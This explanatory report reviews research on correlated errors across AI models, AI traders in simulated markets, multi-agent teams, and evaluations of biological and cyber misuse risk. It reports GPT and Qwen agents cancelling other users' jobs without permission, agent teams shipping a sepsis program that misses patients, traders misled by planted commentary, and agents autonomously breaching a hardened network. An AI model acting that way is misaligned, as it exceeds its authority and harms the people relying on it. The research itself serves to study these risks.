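Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others, rather than from how companies build models. Imagine a test where every model gets the easy half of the questions right and independently has an even chance on each question in the hard half. Every model scores 75 per cent. If errors were independent across the whole test, two models with that score would both be wrong on 6.25 per cent of questions. They are actually both wrong on 12.5 per cent, because all the errors fall in the hard half. Error consistency is one third, even though neither model's answer to a given question depends on the other's.

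Goel and colleagues checked for this and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cast much more doubt on the earlier estimates, including those Garg helped produce. They reanalysed data from both leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they let difficulty vary between questions, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

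The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same false fact, the question about it looks hard, and the method attributes the shared error to the question. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which appeared almost unrelated when analysed alone. The correlation between them showed up only as the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

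Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models on HELM err independently or are so alike that the test could not detect their similarity. On Hugging Face, the models clustered by developer and model family rather than by strengths in particular subjects, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also suggests that question difficulty does not fully explain the correlation between models. It compared ten models on 62 questions, and the correlation between the top performers still averaged 0.84 after an adjustment for hard questions.

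A shared error does the same damage to someone relying on two models, whatever its cause. In the imagined test, two checkers both miss 12.5 per cent of cases either way. But the cause does affect the remedy. If a scan is too blurred for any model to read, a hospital needs a better scan, whereas a differently trained model might help if the first two have learned the same false information.

Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so random choice is too low a baseline even for models that have little in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and other recent ones, five times on each question from ten sets of tests. For each pair of models, they set the baseline by using the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. The pairs still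 shared wrong answers more than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Hard questions may account for part of that, because the baseline also uses each model's overall error rate.

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would make the same mistakes by comparing their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. They compressed each pair's answers as one file. The more space this saved compared with compressing them separately, the more patterns the answers had in common. After they removed the effect of character frequency, the excess of shared wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared mistakes.

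But similar-looking output can also mislead. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), coding assistants make programmers' style more uniform and spread arbitrary defaults, such as using 42 as the starting number for random choices, while the ways programmers solve problems stay diverse. Tieman and Markou found a modest correlation (about −0.2) between difference and shared failure, so their method may help a buyer choose between two candidate models but can't certify that the models are independent.

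### The same 568 forecasts

Forecasting looks like a more realistic test than multiple choice, since people do ask chatbots about the future. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events that people had forecast on the website Metaculus and whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

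These correlations are weaker evidence of shared faults than they look, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. If every event were a coin flip and two forecasters each said 50 per cent, give or take an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points, both forecasts would usually be too low when the event happened and too high when it didn't. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than any of Spiro's figures, even though the forecasters share no fault. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research. That comparison is fair only if the people forecast events that were about as hard to predict.

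The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Luck alone would rarely produce an average error of more than about 4 points over 568 unrelated questions.

Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the questions as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly with extreme confidence. Dropping them barely changed the average correlation, which rose from 0.77 to 0.78. This rule would miss an outcome that only one or two of the models had seen.

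In a second study, Spiro tested whether the models' biases had affected human forecasts. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the actual outcomes. After adjusting for the outcomes, Spiro found no significant evidence that the models had influenced the crowd.

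This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the crowd forecast is a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would hardly move. In addition, the AI forecasts came from later models that nobody could have consulted in February 2023.

### The model that answered "A"

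*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether several models fail the same group of questions because they lack the same piece of knowledge, as researchers often infer. It found that much of the pattern had other causes.

Ali first had single models answer the same questions many times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between attempts, so it can't cause two questions to be answered correctly on the same attempts and incorrectly on the others. Ali detected no such pattern in 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed (the starting number for the model's random choices). The pattern appeared when all the questions in one attempt shared a seed, and also when they shared the worked examples in the prompt, so the test setup produced it in those runs.

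Ali then gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models, reordering the options so that the right answer appeared once at each letter. After overall ability, the largest pattern in the results depended on the letter of the right answer rather than on the question. Much of this pattern came from a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 per cent of the time with the options in their original order, and so often appeared to know the answer when it was "A". Ali next counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions. The remaining pattern was barely distinguishable from chance and depended on a few models, mainly two pairs of near-duplicates, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

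Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, while Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer the models chose. A habit of favouring one letter, found mostly in one small model, can't explain why nearly every pair on two leaderboards agreed more often than chance would predict. Still, if several models favour the same letter, they will agree more often when they err, and a baseline of random wrong answers doesn't account for that.

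### When every system fails the same person

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures outcome homogenization by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail 10 per cent of people, independent failures would leave 0.1 per cent of people failed by all three. If the real figure is 2 per cent, the ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 means that the systems all fail the same person no more often than chance predicts. Agreement between pairs of systems does not show how many people every system fails.

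*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison for nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three of the systems recognised spoken commands, three judged emotions from faces and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. On all 11 datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would by chance.

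In one set of recordings of spoken digits, the three speech systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9 per cent, for a ratio of about 5. In another set, the systems were far more accurate and all three failed on only about 0.2 per cent of recordings, yet the ratio was roughly 200 because chance alone would have produced almost no joint failures. The ratio measures how strongly failures coincide, but estimating how many people they affect also requires the percentage of joint failures.

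Improvements to individual systems did little to reduce the errors that all the systems shared. When Amazon's text system improved between 2020 and 2021 on one set of reviews, it corrected 78 of the cases that both rival systems also got wrong, but it made 78 new errors on other cases that both rivals got wrong. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues studied, cases that every other system got wrong made up 27 per cent of the possible corrections but only 10 per cent of the actual ones.

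Here too, difficulty partly explains the joint failures. They were more common for faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, but they also occurred when the labellers agreed. Toups and colleagues could reproduce the overall pattern with difficulty alone only by assuming that about a quarter of the cases were some 3.5 times as hard as average.

Toups and colleagues compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions and found that the dermatologists' errors coincided more than the models' did. Replacing doctors with models would therefore not necessarily make errors more correlated, but it might change which patients those errors affect. On images of the darkest skin, the rate at which both models failed was 8.2 percentage points higher than expected by chance, while on the lightest skin it was 1.5 points lower. The dermatologists showed no significant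 difference by skin tone.

### Shared data, shared models and copied weaknesses

Companies reveal little about how they train their models, so comparing finished products can't isolate what makes their errors alike. Bommasani and colleagues therefore trained three models of their own on US census records, one each to predict whether a person had a job, how the person's income compared with the poverty line, and whether the person had health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each learned from a separate sample from the same source. Sharing the records usually increased the number of people for whom all three predictions were wrong, although average accuracy hardly changed. The failures were concentrated on particular individuals far more than on racial groups, so an audit that compared only racial averages could have missed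 them.

Bommasani and colleagues also expected models built on a shared foundation model to fail the same people more often. They built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some used CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and text from the web, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Instead, the models without a shared foundation failed the same people most often. The researchers suggest that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid.

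How developers adapted the foundation model also mattered. For both images and text, adding a simple final layer and leaving the rest unchanged produced more joint failures than fine-tuning the whole model. But in the text experiments, a method that left 99.92 per cent of the original parameters unchanged produced a similar level of joint failure to one that altered all of them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the number of shared parameters poorly predicts how similar two systems' failures will be. Their models were small by current standards and their tasks were narrow, so the surprising CLIP result may not carry over to chatbots.

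Another possible cause is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) studies whether distillation spreads security weaknesses. Its score is the smallest number of different attacks needed to compromise a given share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. If the target is 17 models out of 20, the score is 0.05 when one attack works on all 17 and 0.85 when each needs its own attack. A low score means that the models share weaknesses, however strong or weak each is individually.

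In a controlled experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied models that read handwritten digits on labels from one teacher model. Fewer attacks were then enough to compromise most of the pool, but each model was about as hard to attack as before, so testing them one at a time would have missed the change. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or trained on outputs attributed to Claude Opus also scored lower than the models they were built from. The researchers assumed an attacker with full access to every model, which is more than most attackers of a commercial service have.

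Some shared mistakes may originate with people. In a third study, Spiro compared the subjects on which models and Metaculus forecasters were most biased. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which would fit models learning human biases from human writing. This is weak evidence because it covers only five subject categories. If models do learn biases this way, companies that never copy one another's models or code could still produce models with the same errors.

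### From a wrong answer to a loss

When one model grades another, errors they share measurably distort the grades. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored higher, with 51 per cent against the small Qwen model's 41 per cent. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher marks, even after an adjustment for accuracy. A company that used such a judge to choose a safer model could choose the wrong one.

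In these tests, a wrong answer about history counts the same as a wrong dose, and nobody acts on either, so the results don't show whether shared mistakes lead to injuries or financial losses. In a pharmacy, a pharmacist might notice the wrong dose, or might trust it more because two models agree. The commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied were in use, but as Toups explains in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the researchers did not know where or by whom. They therefore could not say how the joint failures had affected people's lives.

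Kim and colleagues came closest to tracing the consequences of errors, in a simulation of hiring. They had 20 models score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the scores with their own ratings. The models' deviations from these ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

Suppose 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms choose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants get no interview. If they all use one model, 75 per cent get none. When the firms used different models, about 20 per cent still got none, though some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job.

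The researchers then let each firm hire one person and each applicant accept one job. Firms hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix of models, but the models were also more accurate, which helped the firms more than the similar errors hurt them. Firms did worst when they all used one model picked at random. Applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they preferred when all firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts.

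## Simulated markets and groups of AI agents

When AI traders make the same mistake in a market, they move the price that every trader sees next, so the mistake can grow or other traders can correct it. Two models giving the same wrong answer on a test has no such effect. Researchers have begun to study these effects by letting AI agents trade in simulated markets and work together in simulated workplaces.

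### Seven models and 64 trades

Ross and colleagues asked seven models how much of a stock to buy or sell in 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between the stock's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Buying an underpriced stock helps to correct its price, so the researchers estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap and removed that response. They then measured the correlation between what remained of the models' trades in each of the 21 pairs.

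The correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The variance of a single model's leftover behaviour was 0.021, and averaging over an unlimited number of such models would reduce it only to an estimated 0.010, or about half. Those figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48.

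Leftover behaviour is not always a mistake. If two models both sell when analysts become pessimistic, their leftover behaviour is correlated even if selling is sensible.

A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a higher floor. Suppose two models react identically to analysts, which gives each 1 unit of variance, and each adds 1 unit of its own random noise. Each model's total variance is then 2 units, their correlation is 0.5, and the floor is 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit. If a more capable pair reacts to analysts in the same way but has only a ninth of a unit of noise each, the correlation rises to 0.9 and the floor is still 1 unit. Ross and colleagues report a single floor for all their models, so their figures do not show whether the floor rises with capability.

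The 21 pairs are also weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be, because each model appears in six pairs. One unusual model could affect more than a quarter of the data.

### Three pairs from the same provider

In this experiment, sharing a provider did not significantly predict how alike two models were. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more wrong answers on both of the leaderboards they studied.

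The difference is most likely due to sample size. Ross and colleagues list eight models for their experiments, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same provider. Some of those pairs are also poorly matched. Meta's two models, for example, scored 34.7 and 75.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Kim and colleagues had 2,485 pairs on the smaller leaderboard and more than 60,000 on the larger one, enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points.

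The two teams also measured different things. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Ross and colleagues compared trade sizes. The closest match to the trading experiment is Kim and colleagues' résumé test with 20 models, which also used correlations. In that test, sharing a company raised the correlation by an estimated 0.021 (standard error 0.012), which again was not significant.

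Both sets of results are consistent with a provider effect too small to detect without a large sample. Both teams found that more capable models behave more alike, which is a good reason not to rely on a second provider for independence. But a null result from three pairs is too little evidence to tell a bank that a second provider would not help at all.

### Better prices, then much worse ones

Ross and colleagues next built a market in a single share. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. AI traders saw the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The other traders bought and sold at random. Each market used only one AI model, and the researchers ran each arrangement five times.

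As AI traders replaced random ones, the average distance between the price and the true value, called the tracking error, fell steadily with all three models tested. In markets with only AI traders, it was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously. Acting alike helped here because the traders all pushed the price in the right direction. But random traders are an easy baseline to beat for anyone with an estimate of the true value.

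In the last experiment, every AI trader received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. All eight claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and recommended using a lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, the tracking error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was harmless, but with the false commentary only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's did so.

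This shows that AI traders can fail together, but not that they failed because their models were alike. When the true value was 100, any trader that followed the commentary would have aimed for a price of about 77 to 80, whichever model it ran. In Ross and colleagues' framework, the commentary is part of the shared environment, and mixing model families cannot remove that environment's effect. To separate the two causes, they would have needed to give the same commentary to a mixture of models and different commentary to copies of one model, but they did neither.

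Each arrangement with false commentary had only three runs, and the market lacked some ordinary protections. The random traders never looked for bargains, whereas real investors could profit by buying an underpriced share. The AI traders also started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main source of behaviour shared across model families in their market. Real investors start with different portfolios, so they would be less synchronised.

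### One fake headline, three models

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested mixed markets. They recorded how three models, GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash, would trade a holding of 300 shares in various situations. After an unsourced headline about a fraud investigation, GPT sold in 77 per cent of cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the whole holding. The researchers then simulated an hour of trading by hundreds of agents that followed these recorded decisions. They defined a flash crash as a fall to at least 5 per cent below the share's true value.

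With 200 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 92 per cent of runs. A market with equal numbers of agents from all three models crashed just as often, and with 400 agents the mixed market crashed every time. Mixing the models gave no protection because all three reacted to the headline in the same way.

Mixing models had more effect when the fall began with a large sale by someone other than the AI agents. Without AI agents, this sale lowered the price by 9.2 per cent. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 17.3 per cent and adding 400 Gemini agents increased it to 10.8 per cent, while GPT agents made no difference. With a mixture, the price fell by 12.8 per cent, close to the average of the three single-model results (12.4 per cent). Mixing therefore led to a smaller fall than DeepSeek alone, but a larger one than Gemini or GPT alone.

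The models reacted differently to false news. In 2013, hackers posted a false report on the Associated Press's Twitter account. When shown this tweet or a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90 per cent of decisions, while GPT held its shares in 318 of 324, usually replying that the news needed confirmation. A second model can therefore protect against some false information, although a buyer of these models might not know in advance which one will avoid acting on it.

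Varying the agents' timing did more to prevent crashes than mixing their models. All the agents normally made a decision every four minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 13 per cent of headline runs, down from 100 per cent. With 600 agents, the figure was still 97 per cent. An automatic rule that freezes the agents' orders after a sharp fall, without consulting any model, works even if every agent is identical. It cut the average deepest fall after the headline from about 9.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

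### When the mixture is the unstable market

Mixing models can even create instability. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) set up markets in which six AI agents repeatedly forecast the price of an asset. The price in each round was the average forecast plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. An asset worth 60 stays at 60 if everyone forecasts 60, but its price rises to about 98 if everyone forecasts 100. Optimistic forecasts are therefore partly self-fulfilling, and a bubble can form without any outside shock.

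Most models behaved consistently when all six agents ran the same one. Markets of Gemini-3-Flash agents stayed at 60 every time, for example, while those of Qwen3-14B agents always formed bubbles. The researchers then combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs. Someone who had picked one of the six models at random for the whole market would have had a one in three chance of a bubble. In another experiment, a single Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen agents abandoned its forecast of 60 and began to follow the trend, which made the swings larger. (Human players in an earlier version of the game formed bubbles in five markets out of six, so AI agents are not necessarily worse than people.)

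An experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, is more reassuring. They repeated a study of 32 finance professionals, using four language models in place of the professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models followed their private clue in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They ignored it in favour of the trading history in at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals. However, models instructed to maximise profit began to follow earlier trades when this was profitable, though they still missed most of those opportunities.

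Hansen and Lee studied herding, in which traders copy one another, and set aside the question of shared models. A thousand copies of a model can all sell at once without watching one another if they read the same headline. Each agent in this experiment had its own clue, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when all the agents receive the same false clue.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

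Outside finance, people increasingly send their own AI agents to deal with shared calendars, budgets and software. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of doing this in 77 scenarios. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. They used up to five models in each of four settings:

- Researchers shared a limited budget for running AI jobs overnight.
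- Programmers tried to get their corrections into a shared program before a deadline.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups arranged shared meals or trips, and one member had a special request.

Separate agents produced worse group outcomes in all four settings. The table gives average scores for two Claude models in the first three settings. The best possible score is 100.

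| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Shared program | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the meal and trip settings, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid before reading it. In the budget setting, many agents did nothing. In groups of four, two thirds of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with only a tenth in groups of sixteen.

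A group's total score can hide harm to individuals. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, on average 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

Better rules removed much of the gap between separate agents and a single agent. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Separate Opus 5 agents then scored 95, up from their earlier score and above the 84 for a single agent without these instructions. The disadvantage of separate agents depends partly on how people organise them. But when the agents belong to strangers, there may be nobody with the authority to set the rules.

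The experiments compared the two arrangements while the models were working normally, so they did not test what happens when the single agent breaks down. If it sometimes failed completely and separate agents never did, the single agent would still have the better average for Opus 5 unless it failed in more than about 12 per cent of runs with the shared program, or 53 per cent with the shared budget. This calculation favours the single agent by ignoring any extra harm from failing every user at once. It also favours separate agents by assuming they never fail, even though the agents in each team ran the same model and a bad update could stop them all.

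### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with agents that shared a goal. They asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model.

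The instructions required a program that caught at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

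Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent, which means about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not consistently grow with capability. In a second task, where agents chose news articles to recommend and had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

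Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than a team. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the original gap. Most of this share came from whether an agent tried to fix the problem.

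This analysis alone does not prove the cause. The model that read the records already had each program's performance results, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The researchers' changes to the teams are better evidence. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. This fits the explanation that teams need a particular agent to take charge, although the best arrangement only partly closed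 the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

Teams of agents can also be less competent than a single agent. On CooperBench, a set of 652 programming tasks, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half the rate of one agent doing both parts of the work.

These results count against the idea that dividing work among separate agents makes it safer. Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues used different models within a team, so they did not test whether mixing them would help. A hospital that had nine copies of one model write its sepsis program would still be exposed to that model's faults, and would also have to make sure one of the copies checked the finished program.

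## Trials and tests of the harm one user can do with AI

In the simulated markets and workplaces, harm built up from the combined behavior of many agents. The strongest argument for putting output-level harm first involves only one user and one system. If a single answer could help someone start a pandemic, or a single run of an AI agent could cripple a power grid, the damage would be just as bad even if nobody else had ever used the system.

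### A few answers that cause most of the deaths

Harmful outputs vary so much in severity that a tiny fraction of them may account for most of the expected harm. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Kind of output | Expected number a year | Deaths from each | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to one person | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Help with a local attack | 10 | 10 | 100 |
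| Help with starting a pandemic | 0.001 | 10 million | 10,000 |

The pandemic, the rarest kind of harm, accounts for 90 per cent of the 11,100 expected deaths. Halving its chance would lower the total by 45 per cent, while preventing every death from bad advice would lower it by 9 per cent.

This result depends almost entirely on the yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the pandemic accounts for only 100 of 1,200 expected deaths, and bad advice matters most. We can't tell from past incidents which figure is closer, because even at 1 in 1,000 there is a 90 per cent chance that a century would pass without such an attack. Researchers therefore try to measure how much AI would help someone who attempted one.

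### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For biology, the best evidence of this kind is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks of summer 2025 in a Massachusetts laboratory, working on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

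Very few people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In that group, 69 per cent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. But participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

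The trial is better at ruling out a huge benefit than a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Even modest help from AI to an attacker matters if the argument from severity is right. Suppose that without AI the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, it would add 400 expected deaths a year. Multiplying the chance by 2.62 would add 1,620.

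An attack would require much more than a laboratory task, though. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one complete project. They also had the models run without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests, so an ordinary user might have got less help. But they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since better models and more practised users could achieve more.

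### What newer models change

Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, as Anthropic explained when it released Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

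The CB-1 judgement is the strongest reason to doubt the trial's reassuring result, because it concerns people much like the participants. If Anthropic is right, a 2026 model could give a beginner help that the trial did not detect with 2025 models. But Anthropic is judging what a model could do, not counting how many beginners succeed, and such judgements can be badly wrong. For example, specialists and skilled forecasters wrongly predicted that 27 per cent of the trial's AI group would finish the core tasks.

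Anthropic no longer rules out that its models could meaningfully help trained scientists with dangerous biology. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* quotes a September 2026 report in which the company said that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, one of those in the trial, were well below the level at which they could give a sophisticated user such help. Anthropic wrote of today's models that "we cannot make that same assurance".

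In June 2026 Anthropic also called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards this model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later had expert teams work with Mythos 5.2, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have completed their task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

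In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt matters because Anthropic relies heavily on such exercises. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, found that the decision on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on people's attempts to get expert-level help from the model.

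According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold has also changed, from helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could meet the old wording without meeting the new one, so "not CB-2" in late 2026 may be less reassuring than it was a year earlier.

### Twelve runs out of twelve

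Testers can let an AI agent carry out a whole cyberattack on a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its hardest such network to resemble one at a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The agent had to take control of the company's research systems without human help.

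Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Progress had been fast. In April 2026, the first model AISI saw complete a much easier network did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

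The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no defenders watched for intruders or responded to them. A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login details. The network was also small and used none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

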